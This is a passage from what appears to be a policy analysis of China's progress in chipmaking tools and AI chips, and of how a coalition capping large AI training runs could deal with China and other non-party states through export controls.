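China has begun to make its own immersion machines. Tom's Hardware reports that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, plans to deliver about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML deploys around 130 in a typical year. The Chinese machine reportedly prints 28-nanometre features in one exposure and can reach 7 nanometres with multipatterning. Its speed and accuracy are not public. An earlier test model resembled a machine that ASML introduced in 2008.

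Many of the critical parts come from Japan, and delays at suppliers there have limited production to about five machines. Japan could probably slow the project more by restricting those parts than the Netherlands could by refusing to sell more finished machines. Chinese companies will try to replace the parts too, but restricting the supply of parts is currently the most effective control that nobody has fully used.

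Chinese EUV machines are much further away. A prototype in Shenzhen, completed in early 2025 with components from older ASML systems, can generate EUV light but had produced no working chips when Reuters reported on it that December, according to TrendForce (2025). The government wants chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. One Chinese team has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, while ASML's production machines use roughly 600. A weaker source requires longer exposures, so a working machine with a 100-watt source would still produce far fewer wafers.

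### Does denial speed up substitution?

Chinese factories bought 35 per cent of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier, Tom's Hardware reports. The rise began at about the same time as the American controls. Since the end of 2025, factories that add capacity have had to buy at least half of the new equipment from domestic suppliers, which gives Chinese toolmakers customers even if their machines are worse than foreign ones.

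After the United States blocked the H20 in 2025, officials in Beijing pushed companies towards domestic chips, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, which relays an article by The Register. Eric Xu of Huawei admits that his company's chips are slower than imported ones but argues that customers can count on getting them. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* attributes the forecast to orders from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

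China also had its own reasons to build this industry and started before the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors part of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Huawei released the first version of its alternative to Nvidia's software in 2018, four years before Washington restricted AI chips. The toolmaker Naura earned 6 billion yuan in 2020.

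Both claims are probably right, but they concern different groups. The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry anyway, whereas Chinese AI companies wanted the best chips and had little reason to help Huawei improve its own until they were denied better ones. Epoch AI describes how this process could reinforce itself as developers find faults in Huawei's software and Huawei fixes them. But it judges that the process is still at an early stage, and that Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them.

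The extra motivation created by the controls has also achieved little where the technology is hardest. Domestic suppliers provided more than 40 per cent of the equipment for etching and depositing thin films in 2025, but only 18 per cent of the lithography equipment, most of it for older chips and packaging. In March 2026 the heads of several leading Chinese chip companies jointly called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". Huawei is limited to a 7-nanometre process and short of HBM, which would be unlikely if the controls had mainly helped China.

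A coalition that wants to pressure China into joining needs to know how soon Chinese production could replace a third of open supply, the break-even share in the earlier example. Companies applied to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and similar chips, equal to about 15 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output. The table assumes that China would keep buying that share of Nvidia's output in an open market.

| Year | Chinese open-market demand (H100-equivalents) | Huawei's output | Share of demand replaced |
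|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.4 million | 880,000, mostly without Chinese HBM | 26% |
| 2028 | 15 million | 1 million, with Chinese HBM only | 7% |
| 2030, optimistic for Huawei | 15 million | 12–18 million | 80–120% |

The last row keeps demand at the 2028 level and uses an Epoch AI scenario in which China multiplies its HBM capacity by 18 between the end of 2026 and 2030. This row is a best case for Huawei, and smuggling would raise every percentage in the table. The table still suggests that pressure on China would work best in the few years between the stockpiled memory running out and Chinese HBM production catching up. If denial brings the 2030 scenario forward by two years, it shortens that period considerably. A coalition that expects to agree on a cap soon can accept this risk more easily than one that expects to need a decade.

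### Other states, and China as a supplier

Few other non-parties could do what China has done. China had a huge domestic market, tens of billions of dollars a year for equipment, an established electronics industry, and engineers who had worked at ASML and TSMC, yet it still imports critical parts. India and the Gulf states have some of these advantages but would have to import nearly every machine, so suppliers could stop them early.

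The states best placed to make AI chips outside the cap are current suppliers such as South Korea and Taiwan. Both still need machines from ASML, so a coalition could stop them from expanding production by withholding those machines. But their existing factories could already make many times the chips needed for a forbidden training run, so the coalition has to recruit these states before it does anything else.

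Most other non-parties would find it easier to buy chips from China than to copy its chip industry. For now Huawei has few to export. According to ServerNews, Xu says the company cannot meet Chinese demand and supplies only a limited number of foreign customers. But 2 per cent of its 2026 output would equal 17,600 H100s, more than a small state needs to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. China could spare that many for a political partner, much as it supplied reactors to Pakistan.

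If China joined the cap, it would have to refuse such sales. It has the legal means, perhaps more than the Netherlands or Japan do. CSIS counts at least five laws since 2020 that give Beijing new economic powers, including its own version of the Entity List and controls that apply to a single country or to goods outside China. The same rules would have to cover Chinese toolmakers, because Naura is now the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment and its machines could help an outsider build a factory.

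China would want something in return, and would obviously ask for access to EUV machines. Selling them would be the most dangerous concession, since China would keep the factories it built with them if it later left the agreement. The other members could instead offer finished chips in monitored data centres and continue servicing the DUV machines China already has. They could withdraw both if China left, although by 2030 it may no longer need either.
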